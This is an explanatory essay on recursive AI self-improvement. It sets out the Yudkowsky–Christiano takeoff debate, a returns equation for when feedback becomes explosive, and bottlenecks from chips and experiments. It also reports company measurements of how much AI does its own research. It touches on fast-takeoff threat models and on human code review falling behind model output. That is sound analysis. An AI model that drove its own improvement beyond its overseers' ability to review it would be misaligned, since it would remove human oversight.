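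The physics makes the analogy stronger than Yudkowsky's version. Fermi's reaction was slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons from splitting uranium come out seconds late. Without them, his pile would have been below the threshold, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. At 1.02, it would no longer have needed the late neutrons and would have doubled many times a second. The steps in AI research that only people can do may limit its speed in the same way. If AI took over the last of them, research could suddenly go much faster, even though the AI had become only slightly more capable. Some steps, such as training a large model, would still be slow.

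Yudkowsky guessed that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come a month, or possibly an hour, before a great one. He argued that people took 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own mental systems to barely able to build AI, which is a very short time in evolutionary terms. We can't infer much from this comparison about how long each cycle of AI research will take.

### Christiano's halving series

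Christiano's own picture is also explosive. At some point, he said, AI will make the entire field of AI research move twice as fast. It may then take another six months for the speed to double again, then three months, and so on. The total is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-\tfrac{1}{2}} = 12 \text{ months}$$

| Months after AI first doubles the speed of research | Speed, compared with people alone |
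|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 times |
| 9 | 8 times |
| 10.5 | 16 times |
| 11.25 | 32 times |
| 11.6 | 64 times |

The speed increases continuously, but in the twelfth month it rises beyond any limit. In reality something would stop the increase, though perhaps not before AI had far surpassed people. Yudkowsky had published much the same series, about the speed of computers, in *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996. So neither man thinks that continuous growth has to be slow.

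Growth like this can also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies follow the curve in the table six months apart. When the leader's research runs at 4 times human speed, the follower's runs at 2 times. Five months later, the leader's runs at 24 times and the follower's at about 3.4 times. The balance of power between them could shift abruptly even though neither company's progress had jumped.

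Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about where the process of AI improving AI starts. Christiano compared AI overtaking human researchers to cultural evolution overtaking genetic evolution, which he said happened when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that earlier system.

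This argument works if self-improvement gets gradually faster. It fails if the earlier system lacks something the loop needs, because then that system wouldn't explode at all, even slowly. Yudkowsky imagined something like this happening in a laboratory whose AI had only tentatively helped to build smaller AIs. The staff try using the next version to improve itself, it does much better than they expected, and they give it ten times the computing power. He stressed that this was only one possibility.

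He also asked whether journal editors could delay everything Christiano forecast by refusing to work faster. Christiano replied that his forecast was about the field's overall output, including the effect of every real bottleneck. He said that if a human gatekeeper always kept that output from doubling, his forecast would have been wrong.

### When feedback sustains itself

A simple equation separates loops that die down from loops that explode:

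$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A^{r}$$

Here A measures how good AI algorithms are, with today's level set at 1, and g is their growth rate today. The returns parameter r is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in the algorithms speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | All later doublings |
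|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Ever slower |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Always 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | All over within about 8 years of the start |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | All over within 2 years of the start |

If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. If r is 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. In Christiano's series, r is 2. An r of 1.2 is also above the threshold, but the change would take most of a decade.

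Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In their basic model, r has two parts:

$$r = s + b\,c$$

The first part, s, is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. Past discoveries may supply tools for later work, but they also use up the easy ideas. In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1. The second part is the loop through AI, in which c is how much an improvement in algorithms raises a model's capabilities, and b is how much those capabilities speed up research. If s is 0.3, the loop has to add more than 0.7 to bring the total above 1. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between diminishing returns and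 self-improvement.

Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. An AI could do all the research and still not cause an explosion if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI became better at finding them. An explosion also doesn't require full automation, since r could exceed 1 while people still did part of the work.

### Two earlier attempts to estimate the returns

Yudkowsky wrote about this question at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report for MIRI. He called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. He looked for evidence in human evolution, the growth of computing power and the improvement of chess programs. For example, our ancestors' brains kept growing for a long time even though large brains use a lot of energy, which suggests that returns to a bigger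 brain weren't falling steeply.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down its curve of returns and say which curves are inconsistent with history. In 2021 he complained that *Takeoff Speeds* did not do this. The standard is fair, but his best evidence is about what helped apes survive and reproduce, and the returns to AI research could be quite different.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a numerical model a decade later in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms.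 He then simulated rising investment together with AI's growing contribution to research on chips and software, and got a median of three years.

That is fast, but it would require little acceleration beyond current trends. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. At those rates, effective compute would rise 10,000-fold in about three and a half years. Davidson's model also assumes that AI gradually becomes able to do more tasks as effective compute grows, so it can show how feedback would speed up a smooth process, but not whether a core of generality exists.

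### Chips and experiments

Limits on chips and experiments enter the equation by lowering r. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. AI that did the first half instantly would only double the project's speed. Amdahl's law gives the general rule:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/q}$$

where p is the share of the time that AI affects and q is how many times faster that share becomes. As q grows, further gains in AI's ability add less and less to the total. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already run into this, as people reviewing the code can't keep up with the model writing it.

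The need for experiments may be the tightest limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If faster thinking is useful only with more experiments, a company with a fixed number of chips can't speed up its research very far. But nobody knows how many experiments cleverer planning can replace, and the one study they cite on this was inconclusive.

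Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs. Past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm brings no benefit until a company has enough chips to use it, so progress stops soon after the supply of chips stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply ran short, they might find algorithms that don't need more chips.

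AI could also produce a spurt of progress that fades. If training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that step free would cut the total cost by only half. The paper expects AI to help most where a computer can check the result cheaply, such as making existing code run faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of network.

Companies can buy more chips, though, because more capable models bring in revenue and investment. World Commerce Review reports that the world's stock of chips doubles every seven months. The added chips make faster progress more likely, but they also make the feedback harder to measure, since they can speed up progress on their own.

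### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

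Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says it used its own models to make the ratings. Rating errors could not easily explain so steep a rise, but the index measures who does the work, while the equation depends on how fast the work goes. If the 26% used to take 26% of the time and Claude now did it instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest would add to that.

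Estimates of the speed-up get smaller as they cover more of the research process. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that they had become about four times as productive. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company stated in its August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Amdahl's law can reconcile the first and last figures. If coding used to take half of research time and became eight times as fast, research overall would be about 1.8 times as fast.

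METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, because people answer such questions unreliably. It also says Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. In September, Anthropic was still tying recursive self-improvement to full automation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company meant its figures to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor on its own. That could be the wrong milestone, since feedback could become self-sustaining earlier.

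OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, it defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A chart from OpenAI's report, reproduced by Willison, shows the median researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth this much, but it could be overestimating their benefit.

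METR ran a more direct test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models work on the highly optimized code with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that agents have so far made only small contributions.

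*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. A company that buys the robot gets a quick harvest, then has to pick the rest by hand. The loop would sustain itself only if the low apples paid for a taller robot each time.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. They estimate that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, meaning that each point increases effort by about 15%.

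Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and wasn't clearly making engineers any faster. If research is now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen about 9% with each point. The paper considers even this estimate too high and concludes that progress isn't yet sustaining itself. Anthropic's August figure of less than a doubling would put the gain at about 4% per point at most.

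This is the best public estimate, but it would be easy to overturn. The 15% assumes that efficiency triples each year, and the paper also lists an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. If that were right and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the staff's own estimate would put the loop above it. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, each of those would have added about 19%. However, both calculations assume the fourfold gain. If the gain were only twofold, both of the other numbers would have to be favourable for the loop to pass the threshold.

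According to the paper, the effect has probably been growing. In METR's note, two of the same researchers write that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an earlier METR study, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

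According to Infobae, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. Stronger feedback from AI-assisted research could explain this, but so could more chips, and the published figure doesn't separate the two. If Anthropic disclosed how its spending on staff, experiments and AI agents had changed over the same period, outsiders could estimate much better how much each explanation contributed.

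An acceleration might be narrow at first. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could quickly become much better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, while progress stayed slow in work whose results are hard to check. The effect on the economy might be small. But they add that such an AI could discover something that makes its successors more broadly capable, such as a way to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that today's models lack something like this, and Sutskever and LeCun also want better ways to learn. So even if scaling fell short of general intelligence, it could still produce an AI that discovers the missing method, when many chips to run it on already exist. For now, though, agents do best when a computer can check their work within minutes, and checking a new way of learning might take months of expensive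 experiments.
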